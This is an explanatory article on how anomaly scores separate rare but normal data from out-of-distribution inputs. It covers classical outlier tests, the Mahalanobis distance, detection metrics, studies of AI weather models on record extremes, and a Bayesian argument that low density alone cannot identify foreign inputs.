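# Telling Rare but Normal Data from Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Anomaly Scoring

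## What an anomaly score measures and what a high score can mean

Anomaly detection is the search for data points that do not fit the rest of a dataset. Banks use it to look for fraud, and machine-learning engineers use it to look for inputs unlike a model's training data. Most methods give each data point an anomaly score, a single number that is higher the further the point is from normal. "Normal" is relative to reference data, a sample of ordinary cases, which for a machine-learning system is usually the training set. When a score passes a chosen limit, the system raises an alarm, which a person then has to interpret.

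The 1949 court case Hadlum v. Hadlum depended on one such number. Mrs Hadlum gave birth 349 days after her husband left for military service, whereas human pregnancies last 280 days on average. *There and Back Again* (Zimek, 2012) compares the case with a record of 13,634 pregnancies, in which 349 days is far out at the long end. This may have been an ordinary but extremely long pregnancy. Mr Hadlum's explanation was that it began some time after he left. If it began 69 days later, it lasted exactly the average time and the date of the birth is unsurprising. Both explanations fit the 349 days, so choosing between them requires judging how often pregnancies last that long and how plausible Mr Hadlum's explanation is.

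Any high anomaly score has two possible explanations. The point may be a tail event, which is a rare draw from the distribution behind the reference data. Or it may be out-of-distribution (OOD), the machine-learning term for a point that comes from a different distribution.

### Distribution, density and support

A probability distribution gives the probability of every set of outcomes that a process can produce. For a fair die, it gives each face a probability of one in six. For pregnancy lengths, it gives the share of pregnancies that fall in any range, such as 270 to 290 days. A point is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the reference data.

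When a quantity varies continuously, each exact value has probability zero, so statisticians work with density. Density is probability per unit of volume at a point, or per unit of length if there is only one measurement. Suppose a machine cuts rods whose lengths are spread evenly between 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres. The density throughout that range is 10 per centimetre, or 1 per millimetre if the same rods are measured in millimetres. A density can therefore exceed 1, and its value depends on the coordinates used, including their units.

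The support of a distribution is the set of values it can produce. The support of a roll of a six-sided die is the whole numbers from 1 to 6, so a recorded 7 cannot be a correctly recorded roll. Few practical cases are this clear. The support of the normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve, is the entire number line, so even a very extreme value could in principle be a draw from it.

### The main kinds of score

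*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) covers four common families of anomaly score. One is the negative log density of the new point under a density fitted to the reference data, so points in sparse regions score high. Distance methods measure how far the new point is from its nearest neighbour in the reference data, or from its nearest few on average, without estimating a density.

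Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and the copy produced by a network trained to compress and rebuild reference data. An early example was the NavLab self-driving van of 1992, whose network predicted a steering angle and also tried to reproduce the camera image. A poor reproduction was a reason to distrust the steering angle. A score based on classifier confidence needs only the classifier's output. The score is one minus the highest class probability, so a probability of 0.98 gives a score of 0.02, and 0.40 gives 0.60. An ordinary input that falls between two familiar classes can also score high, so a high score doesn't show whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

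These scores use different scales, and many have no fixed meaning. The Local Outlier Factor, a popular distance-based score, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. A value near 1 means they are about equally crowded and a value far above 1 marks an outlier, but Zimek complains that nobody has defined "far above". In *There and back again*, Zimek and Filzmoser (2018) trace the difficulty to the preceding two decades of database research, in which outlier scores lost the direct link to probability that statisticians had given them. One remedy is to fit a distribution to the scores and convert each to a number between 0 and 1. This makes the scores easier to read and combine, but it does not change how the points rank or add information about where any point came from.

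### The Mahalanobis distance

One score does have a direct link to probability, provided that the data are normal. With a single measurement the obvious score is the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. With several measurements, as Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani point out, there is no natural ordering by which to call one point more extreme than another. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who was comparing measurements of skulls, proposed a distance in 1936 that supplies one. Its square is

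D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the point, μ is the mean of the reference data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each measurement on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, the covariances that describe how the measurements vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ discounts a deviation along directions in which the data spread widely and magnifies it along directions in which they hardly spread. With one measurement, D is just the number of standard deviations from the mean.

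Dietterich uses a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean (2, 2), variances 1 and 4, and covariance 1.5. The two measurements tend to rise and fall together; their correlation is 0.75. Take the points (3, −2) and (3, 6). Each lies one unit from the mean on the first measurement and four on the second, so a ruler puts both at the same distance, about 4.12. The inverse covariance matrix is 1/1.75 times the matrix with rows (4, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1), which gives:

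- for (3, −2), D² = (4 + 12 + 16) / 1.75 = 18.3
- for (3, 6), D² = (4 − 12 + 16) / 1.75 = 4.6

The middle term accounts for the difference. At (3, 6) both measurements are above average, as expected from their correlation, but at (3, −2) the first is above average and the second is far below.

For normally distributed data with p measurements, D² follows the chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, a standard result taught in a University of Toronto course, among others. This lets us convert D² into a probability. With two measurements, the chance that D² exceeds some value t is e^(−t/2). That chance is 1% at t = 9.21, which matches the value in Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square*. About one draw in ten lies at least as far out as the point (3, 6), which is well inside this limit, but only about one in 9,300 lies as far out as (3, −2), which is outside it.

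For a normal distribution, D² carries the same information as the density, because the negative log density equals D²/2 plus a constant. The result also depends on how accurately μ and Σ are known. Dietterich also estimated both from a sample of 100 points and reported a negative log density of 9.635 at (3, −2) and 2.229 at the estimated mean. Twice the difference is a D² of 14.8, compared with 18.3 using the exact μ and Σ, and the chance becomes about one in 1,650. The point is still far beyond the threshold, but sampling error alone has changed its calculated rarity by a factor of more than five. Real data are often not normal either, and where their tails are heavier than a normal distribution's, more than 1% of ordinary points will exceed 9.21.

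### Thresholds and error rates

The limit of 9.21 is a threshold, a score above which a detector flags a point. To choose a threshold without assuming a particular distribution, practitioners usually score a fresh sample of normal data and take a percentile of the scores. If 10 of 1,000 normal inputs score above 7.3, a threshold of 7.3 has a false-positive rate (the share of in-distribution points flagged as OOD) of about 1%. This method needs only normal data, which are plentiful. Guaranteeing that the detector will catch 95% of OOD inputs, as Dietterich notes, also requires knowing something about their scores, and there may be no sample of OOD inputs before deployment.

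Researchers who have samples of both in-distribution and OOD inputs often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. For example, if three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 5 and two OOD inputs score 4 and 6, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

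FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. If 40 of 100 OOD inputs pass, FPR95 is 40%. Some authors swap the two roles, so readers need to check which version is meant. Dietterich's version, FAR@95%TPR, is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at any such threshold. Dietterich reports a test of a 2018 method that applies the Mahalanobis distance inside an image classifier. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.94, up from 0.90 for plain classifier confidence. At the threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the method classified only 54.5% of the other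 group correctly, compared with 32% for plain confidence. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, even though house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles to a person.

### Outliers in classical statistics

Statisticians had debated what an extreme value means for more than a century before anyone applied the question to neural networks. *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) gives two possible explanations. An outlying value may be "merely an extreme manifestation of the random variability inherent in the data", in which case the analyst should keep it and treat it like the rest. It may instead result from a gross error in the experiment or in the recording, in which case it is worth investigating and possibly rejecting.

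Grubbs's main test computes how many standard deviations separate the largest value from the mean. Ten pieces of copper wire broke at loads of 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572, 572, 578, 584 and 596 pounds. The mean is 575.2 and the standard deviation is 8.70, so the highest value scores (596 − 575.2) / 8.70 = 2.39. If all ten came from one normal population, a score that high would occur by chance not much more than one time in a hundred. Grubbs concludes that somebody should investigate the reading, not that it is wrong. A quicker test by Dixon divides the gap below the top value by most of the sample's range. It gives 0.462 against a critical value of 0.477, so it does not flag the same reading at the 5% level. Grubbs preferred his own test for a single outlier, but the disagreement shows that the choice of test can decide whether a borderline value is flagged.

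An anomaly score also depends on the reference data. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, uses eight measurements of a uranium isotope, seven of them between 199 and 203 and one at 245.57. The outlier scores 2.47, hardly more than the copper wire, although it is plainly far more extreme. Its score is low because it is part of the sample and inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. With eight readings, the score cannot exceed 2.475, however extreme the value. When each suspect value is compared only with the other readings in its sample, the uranium value lies about 37 standard deviations out and the wire about 4.6. Modern detectors mostly avoid this problem by scoring new points against a separate reference set, but it returns when that set contains undetected outliers.

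In a 1980 book, Douglas Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation so far from the others as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism", and computer scientists quote this definition more than any other. We can measure the distance from the data, but we can only guess that a different mechanism produced the observation. Dietterich defines an anomaly by its origin alone, as a point generated by a process other than the one behind the normal data, whether or not it looks odd.

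The number of outliers in a sample can depend on the definition used, as an example in Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993) shows. Nineteen of the twenty values lie between 7.3 and 8.0, and the other is 17.64. An investigation then finds that a wrong instrument setting spoiled four of the measurements, three of which lie among the good values. The sample has one outlier by Hawkins's definition but four by a 1983 definition that counts every value that does not come from the target distribution. The book also describes a simple model of how often bad data go unnoticed, in which good data have a standard deviation of 1 and bad data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. Flagging everything more than 3 from the mean catches only 55% of the bad data.

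Grubbs advises an experimenter who believes that the procedure went badly wrong to discard the reading without a statistical test, even if it agrees perfectly with the others. Knowledge of where a value came from takes priority over its position among the other readings. The tests are for the many cases in which the value itself is the only evidence of trouble.

In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe and Guttman (1960) argue that whether rejecting an outlier is justified depends on the source of the variation. If the analyst could be sure that a large error of measurement or execution had caused the outlier, that the error could not be repaired, and that it was of no interest in itself, the value could be discarded. If the analyst could be sure that the outlier reflected a real peculiarity of the population, it might still make sense to leave it out of an average, but the analyst should report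 it. Usually the analyst cannot be sure, and Anscombe and Guttman call whether a reading is spurious "a matter of conjecture".

So they judge a rejection rule like fire insurance, by its premium and its protection. The premium is the precision lost by discarding good readings when nothing is wrong, and the protection is the precision saved when something is. For a large sample, a premium of 2% (in the variance of the estimate) corresponds to rejecting readings more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean, which discards about 1.7 good readings in every thousand. In 1884 an American named Wright, writing about outliers among astronomical readings, had proposed a similar limit of 3.37, arguing that it would do little damage because it would discard only about one good reading in a thousand. Such a rule is a sound way to protect an average, but it doesn't show whether any single reading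 is faulty.

### What an alarm does and does not establish

By definition, a threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores flags 1% of normal data. A system that receives a million in-distribution inputs a day will therefore raise about 10,000 alarms a day. Moving the threshold to the 99.9th percentile reduces that to about 1,000, and any threshold below the 100th percentile will still flag some normal inputs. Because normal inputs also trigger alarms, an alarm alone cannot show that an input is out-of-distribution.

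The most extreme item in a large collection can look anomalous even when every item is normal, because more draws give more chances of an extreme value. Iglewicz and Hoaglin use the example of a value of 3 from a standard normal distribution. The chance of a single draw being at least that high is 0.00135, but the chance rises to 0.053 for the largest of 40 draws and 0.126 for the largest of 100.

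A high score can come from a tail event or an OOD input. A tail event is an in-distribution point from a region to which that distribution gives little probability. An OOD input is a point from a different distribution, wherever it lands. Dietterich describes a system that sorts photographs of stream insects into 54 classes but also receives images of pebbles, leaves and species outside its training data. An exceptionally large specimen of a known stonefly, from the same streams and photographed with the same camera, is a tail event. A leaf is OOD even if its photograph receives an ordinary score.

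A monitor should keep tail events (rare but normal inputs) in the record, because dropping them would make the reference data narrower than the range of inputs that normally occur. It should treat them as part of the system's normal work, perhaps with extra care. When an input is out-of-distribution, the monitor should look for its source and treat the system's output as unreliable in the meantime, because the developers measured the system's accuracy on a different distribution.

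## What it means for an input to lie outside the training distribution

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution for at least four reasons. It may come from a different source than the training data. It may be something the training source could never produce. It may be something the source could produce but that is absent from the finite training sample. Or it may belong to a new class, or to a familiar class whose appearance has changed. An input can meet one of these conditions but not the others, so researchers who agree on every fact about it can still disagree on whether it is out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which presents a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, found no mathematical definition of the term in earlier work, including the field's founding papers, and proposed its own.

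### Four meanings

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by their source. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that, under this definition, whether an input is OOD does not depend on the model. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs have the same OOD inputs, even if one handles those inputs well.

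Under a stricter definition, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, the set of values that distribution can produce. An example is a 7 recorded for a roll of a six-sided die. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (2023) assumes that an OOD sample comes from a distribution whose support extends outside that of the training distribution. For photographs or weather, nobody can list the support, so a claim that an input is impossible has to rest on theory, such as the laws of physics.

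Coverage is a property of the finite training sample. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes "holes" in a training set of cats and dogs that lacks certain breeds. The source could have supplied those breeds, so collecting more data from it would probably fill the holes without changing its support.

An input can also be defined as out-of-distribution (OOD) by what differs from the training data, either its class or its appearance. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) defines OOD detection by semantic shift, a change in the distribution of the labels, which in practice usually means that new classes appear. In covariate shift, familiar classes look different, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats receives drawings of them. The classifier should still recognise a drawn cat, but it has no correct label for an animal outside its training classes.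 *OpenOOD v1.5* extends the idea to tasks without classes. For example, a sentence unrelated to films is OOD for a model that rates how positive a film review is.

### Four hard cases

| Input | Different source? | Outside the support? | Missing from the sample? | New class or appearance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A house number, for a model of animals and vehicles | Yes | Probably | Yes | New class |
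| A foreign draw in the middle of the normal data | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| A genuine draw beyond every training example | No | No | Yes | No |
| An unusual text, for a model trained on the web | Unclear | Rarely | Often unknown | No fixed list of classes |

All four definitions place the house number outside the training distribution. Only the definition based on support is open to argument, because a source of vehicle photographs could include a van parked in front of a numbered door. The Mahalanobis test that Dietterich reports showed that house numbers can still be hard to detect.

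An input from a different source can still land among the normal data. Suppose normal data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another source has mean 2 and the same standard deviation. About 16% of the inputs from that source then fall within one standard deviation of the normal mean, where training examples are densest. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's sample, a wrong instrument setting spoiled four readings, three of which also landed among the normal data. No score computed from the value alone can separate such an input from the normal data around it, and theorists have proved a general version of this limit for distributions with overlapping supports.

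An input from the training distribution can still exceed every training example, and this becomes likely once a model has processed enough inputs. If a model has n training examples of one continuous measurement and receives one more independent draw from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. The new draw therefore exceeds every training example with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. Among m new draws, the chance that at least one exceeds the training maximum is m/(n + m). For example, a model with 10,000 training examples that then processes 90,000 normal inputs has a 90% chance of receiving at least one value above the training maximum.

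When each input has many measurements, normal inputs often have at least one value outside the training range. With 1,000 independent measurements per input and 1,000 training examples, this happens for about 86% of normal inputs. A rule that calls an input out-of-distribution whenever any measurement is outside its training range would therefore flag most normal inputs.

For a language model trained on much of the public web, the boundary of the training distribution is vague. The training text comes from millions of sources, so almost any new text resembles something that one of them could have produced. The corpus is too large to read and often closed to outsiders, so it can be hard to tell whether it contained anything similar to a given text. The collection date sets one sharp boundary, because an article about a later event cannot be in the sample, though most of its sentences may still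 be ordinary. It is more useful to ask how much similar material the training data held than whether a text is in or out.

### Training sample and underlying population

Weather forecasting has produced the most direct experiments on genuine events missing from the training sample. Most AI weather models learn from about forty years of ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines past observations with a physical model. Forty years is too short to include every event the climate can produce, and a heat wave that occurs on average once in a thousand years has only a 4% chance of appearing in that time.

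Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for one with a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. They made small changes to the atmosphere of 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was over the Atlantic, until the simulated storm turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, which indicates a stronger storm than Sandy, whose pressure fell to 940. None of 1,000 simulations with random changes of similar size came close. Although the model's grid was too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core, the search suggests that such a storm is within the support of the climate, without estimating its probability.

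Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, could compare a sample with its population because both came from a simulation. They ran a simplified climate model in an unchanging climate and trained an AI emulator on 100 years of its output. They then compared the emulator's heat waves over France and the US Midwest with those in 50,000 simulated years. The emulator misjudged how often heat waves of a given strength occur, even for those that recur every few decades. A 100-year sample should contain several such events, so gaps in the sample cannot fully explain the error.

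The real climate is changing, which complicates the distinction between a tail event and an OOD input. If the climate were stable, the argument that gives 1/(n + 1) would apply equally to maxima and minima, and heat and cold records would be about equally common. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counted 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records in 2020, treating each place and time separately. Global warming has shifted the distribution since the reference period of 1979–2017, so some of the heat records come from a different distribution as well as falling outside the range of the sample.

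### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then repeats the step from its own output. The full training set was ERA5 for 1979–2015, and they prepared four reduced versions:

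- One left out every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three categories on the usual five-point scale.
- A control version left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.
- The other two left out strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

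The team trained five networks on each of the five sets and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states of the atmosphere, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set.

The networks trained on the full or control data forecast the storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas the real storms went below 970. If a forecast began after the storm had passed the 988 hPa limit, these networks predicted that it would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control networks reached Category 5 pressure, but every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa.

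The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. The fault would therefore not have shown up in an average accuracy score, and it was not visible in the forecasts themselves.

Training on strong storms from other ocean basins did help. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms did the same for the North Atlantic. Many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as networks trained on the full data.

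The training set without strong cyclones still held many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks with strong tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive mid-latitude storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The networks had therefore seen pressures that low, but never in a storm with the structure of a tropical cyclone.

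The control version is strong evidence that the missing storms, not the smaller dataset, caused the failure. However, the experiment is harsher than a naturally short record, which would lack a few of the rarest storms but not all the Category 3 and 4 storms as well. Strictly speaking, the reduced data follow a different distribution, whose support in the tropics ends at 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but the study tested only FourCastNet, which produces a single forecast from each starting state.

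### A local record with precedents elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm in Dubai dropped 60 mm of rain in twelve hours, averaged over a box 100 km across. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. This made the storm a natural test of learning from other regions, and two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) calls the storm out-of-distribution because its rainfall exceeded the local training maximum, which is a definition by coverage applied to one place. Dubai had seen such wind and such humidity before, but never the combination, which brought exceptional amounts of moisture north.

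They distinguish two ways in which a model could forecast such a storm. In extrapolation, it generalises from weaker storms in the same place. In translocation, it uses storms of similar or greater strength that formed in the same way elsewhere. To tell the two apart, they trained GraphCast further on data with the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai capped at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, while its forecasts of the wider circulation remained good. This is good evidence for translocation, but leaving the storms out of training would have provided a stronger test, because the altered data showed strong storms with too little rain, and GraphCast may have learned that false relationship and applied it to Dubai.

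A model can forecast an event poorly even when its training data includes a similar one. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm for five storms elsewhere that each produced at least 90 mm in twelve hours, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Part of the reason is that neural networks tend to smooth out small, intense features, and they do this more at longer range. Another model, FuXi, predicted a peak of about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The local record lacked a comparable storm in both cases, so this cannot explain the difference. An underestimated extreme is therefore weak evidence that the event was outside what the model had learned.

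### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on a much larger set of events. They compared them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for 1979–2017 at the same place and in the same calendar month. The AI models were mostly more accurate on weather as a whole, but HRES had smaller errors on heat, cold and wind records at almost every forecast range. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far a record exceeded the previous one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

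Two papers from October 2026 dispute this: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues). Their main objection is that the AI models in the comparison each issue a single forecast, and training on squared error makes that forecast an average of the possible outcomes.

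Suppose that temperatures on a certain day are normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the record is 40°C. The ideal forecast of the average is 38°C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41°C, so the forecast is about 3°C too low. On days that reach at least 42°C, it is nearly 5°C too low on average. The error grows with the margin above the record, even though the forecast equals the true mean.

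HRES is a single simulation of the weather, so it is not pulled towards the average in this way. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days it was above the mean of ECMWF's own set of forecasts in more than 80% of cases. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection by repeating the comparison on events chosen because the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. That check removes the selection effect but still compares an average with a single simulation.

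Both October papers instead compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that together assign a probability to each outcome, using 2022 weather and scores that penalise both missed records and false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' error scores were 18–34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's for heat records and 34–41% lower for cold records. For heat, the advantage grew to 55–62% when the threshold was two standard deviations of local variability above the record. Results for wind were mixed, and one AI ensemble did worse than the physics-based one throughout.

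These scores do not show that the AI ensembles predict unprecedented heat well. The most extreme heat threshold had only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heat wave. Three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based ensemble on those cases, and their overall advantage came from fewer false alarms. For cold, all four did better on the extreme events that occurred, which is more direct evidence of skill beyond the record.

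Wessel and colleagues found that AI ensembles had a more consistent advantage for heat. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for two AI ensembles. The AI ensembles also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by less. The station measurements are important because the two standard reference datasets often differ on which records occurred. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When judged against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage and did worse at some forecast times.

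The choice of reference probably also explains much of the disagreement between the October papers. *Beyond the record*, which mainly uses ERA5, found that the physics-based ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records about eight times too often. Wessel and colleagues, who mainly use the operational analysis and count all records, found that the ensemble predicted records too rarely.

None of the three papers cleanly tests extrapolation. A temperature that is a record in one place may be common in another, and a model trained on global data can learn from both places. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they leave the question open for cyclones and extreme rain.

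### Cyclone forecasts and generated storms

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. The best ensemble, FGN, gave better probabilistic forecasts of a storm's position than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. Its peak winds were too weak at short and medium range, but the relationship between wind and pressure was realistic, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

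This result is compatible with the FourCastNet result, though it looks more favourable. Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold any storms from training, so their models could learn from decades of strong cyclones. The networks trained without strong cyclones also predicted tracks well, because large-scale winds, which are not rare, largely determine where a cyclone goes.

The weak peak winds could come from the rarity of strong cyclones or from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates tropical cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports the second explanation. It describes a model trained on both atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database, which predicted intensity better than specialised regional models. Better examples of strong storms improved the forecasts, even though such storms were still just as rare in the climate.

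A generative experiment appears to contradict the FourCastNet result more directly. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates many possible continuations of a southeast Texas storm from its first hours. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. For Harvey, the median 24-hour rainfall over one group of watersheds was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data.

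StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet because it had to generate an extreme storm on request, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme. Tsao and colleagues also withheld extreme combinations of length and intensity, so the remaining storms may have included some that were nearly as long and others that were nearly as intense. The Harvey result suggests that StormGen can make storms too wet. The evidence is also thin, because the paper does not explain how the team trained the model for this test and gives two conflicting sets of figures for how well the added storms cover possible floods.

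The results depend most on what was missing from training. FourCastNet failed when the training data had no strong tropical cyclones anywhere, but it kept some skill when they were missing from only one ocean. The Dubai storm and most tests on temperature records concern events that are new locally but may have precedents elsewhere. The good results of recent ensembles therefore do not refute the FourCastNet experiment, which nobody has repeated with one of those ensembles.

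Hurricane Lee was a rare but genuine product of the climate. The full training data contained storms of similar strength and the reduced data did not, so only the networks trained on the reduced data had to forecast a storm beyond what they had learned. A detector that correctly classified Lee as rare but genuine would have given no warning that those networks' forecasts were wrong.

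## Why low probability alone cannot identify a foreign input

A perfect model of the climate could estimate how rarely a storm like Hurricane Lee occurs, but it could not give the probability that a particular pressure reading came from such a storm rather than a faulty sensor. That probability also depends on how often sensors fail and which readings they produce when they do. The same problem arises with any foreign, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input, because a model of the normal data describes only one of the two possible origins.

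### The odds of foreign origin

Let p be the density of normal inputs, q the density of foreign inputs, and π the share of all inputs that are foreign. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input with the value x is foreign:

P(foreign | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

The probability that the input is normal has the same denominator, with (1 − π) p(x) on top. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds:

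odds of foreign origin = π / (1 − π) × q(x) / p(x)

The odds that an input with value x is foreign equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the ratio of foreign to normal inputs before observing x. The likelihood ratio is q(x)/p(x), where q is the distribution of foreign inputs and p is the distribution of normal ones. Training on normal data gives an estimate of p, but p alone determines neither factor. If p(x) is low but q(x) is even lower, x is evidence that the input is normal.

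*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with the two overlapping sources already described, bell curves of standard deviation 1 centred on 0 for normal inputs and on 2 for foreign ones. The likelihood ratio of foreign to normal is then e^(2x − 2). The values +3 and −3 are equally rare among normal inputs, with a density of 0.0044 each, but the ratio is e⁴, or about 54.6, at +3 and e⁻⁸, or about 0.00034, at −3.

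Suppose that one input in a thousand is foreign. The prior odds are then 1/999, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 54.6 at +3 gives odds of 0.055. An input at +3 is therefore about 95% likely to be a tail event, even though the foreign source is 55 times as likely to produce that value. At −3, the probability that the input is foreign is about one in three million. An input must exceed 4.45 to be more likely foreign than normal, and only 0.7% of foreign inputs are that high. The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. If one input in ten were foreign, an input at +3 would be 86% likely to be foreign.

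The result also depends on the distribution assumed for foreign inputs. Suppose instead that they are spread widely, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, as they might be if a broken instrument returned almost any value. The rate in the table is still one foreign input per thousand.

| Value | Ratio if q has mean 2, s.d. 1 | Probability of foreign origin | Ratio if q has mean 0, s.d. 10 | Probability of foreign origin |
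|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 54.6 | 5.2% | 8.6 | 0.9% |
| −3 | 0.00034 | 0.00003% | 8.6 | 0.9% |
| +5 | 2,981 | 75% | 23,700 | 96% |
| −5 | 0.000006 | Less than 0.000001% | 23,700 | 96% |

An input at −5, a value that normal inputs hardly ever reach, is almost certainly a tail event under the first alternative but 96% likely to be foreign under the second. Its density under p is the same in both cases, so we could not tell which case applies by improving the estimate of p.

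### When low density is the right score

A detector that ranks inputs by q(x)/p(x) catches the largest possible share of foreign inputs at every false-positive rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this ranking also gives the highest possible AUROC. In the first example, the ratio increases with x, so the best score is x itself, with an AUROC of 0.921. A score based on the true normal density gives +3 and −3 the same score, and its AUROC is 0.855.

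With the broad alternative, the ratio rises with distance from zero in both directions, so ranking inputs by low density is the best possible method. This ranking is also best whenever foreign inputs are spread evenly over the whole range of values, because q is then constant and the ratio depends only on p. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, credit this reading of density scores to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. A detector that flags low densities therefore implicitly assumes something about how foreign inputs are distributed.

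*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* calls density estimation the best possible OOD detection method in theory. This is correct if foreign inputs are evenly spread or fall only where the normal density is zero, but not for the two bell curves, where a simpler score detects foreign inputs better than the exact density does.

### No test works against every alternative

A detector that scores one input at a time needs some assumption about q, the distribution of foreign inputs, even if it knows p, the distribution of normal data, exactly. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that for any such score, there are foreign distributions against which the detector does no better than random guessing.

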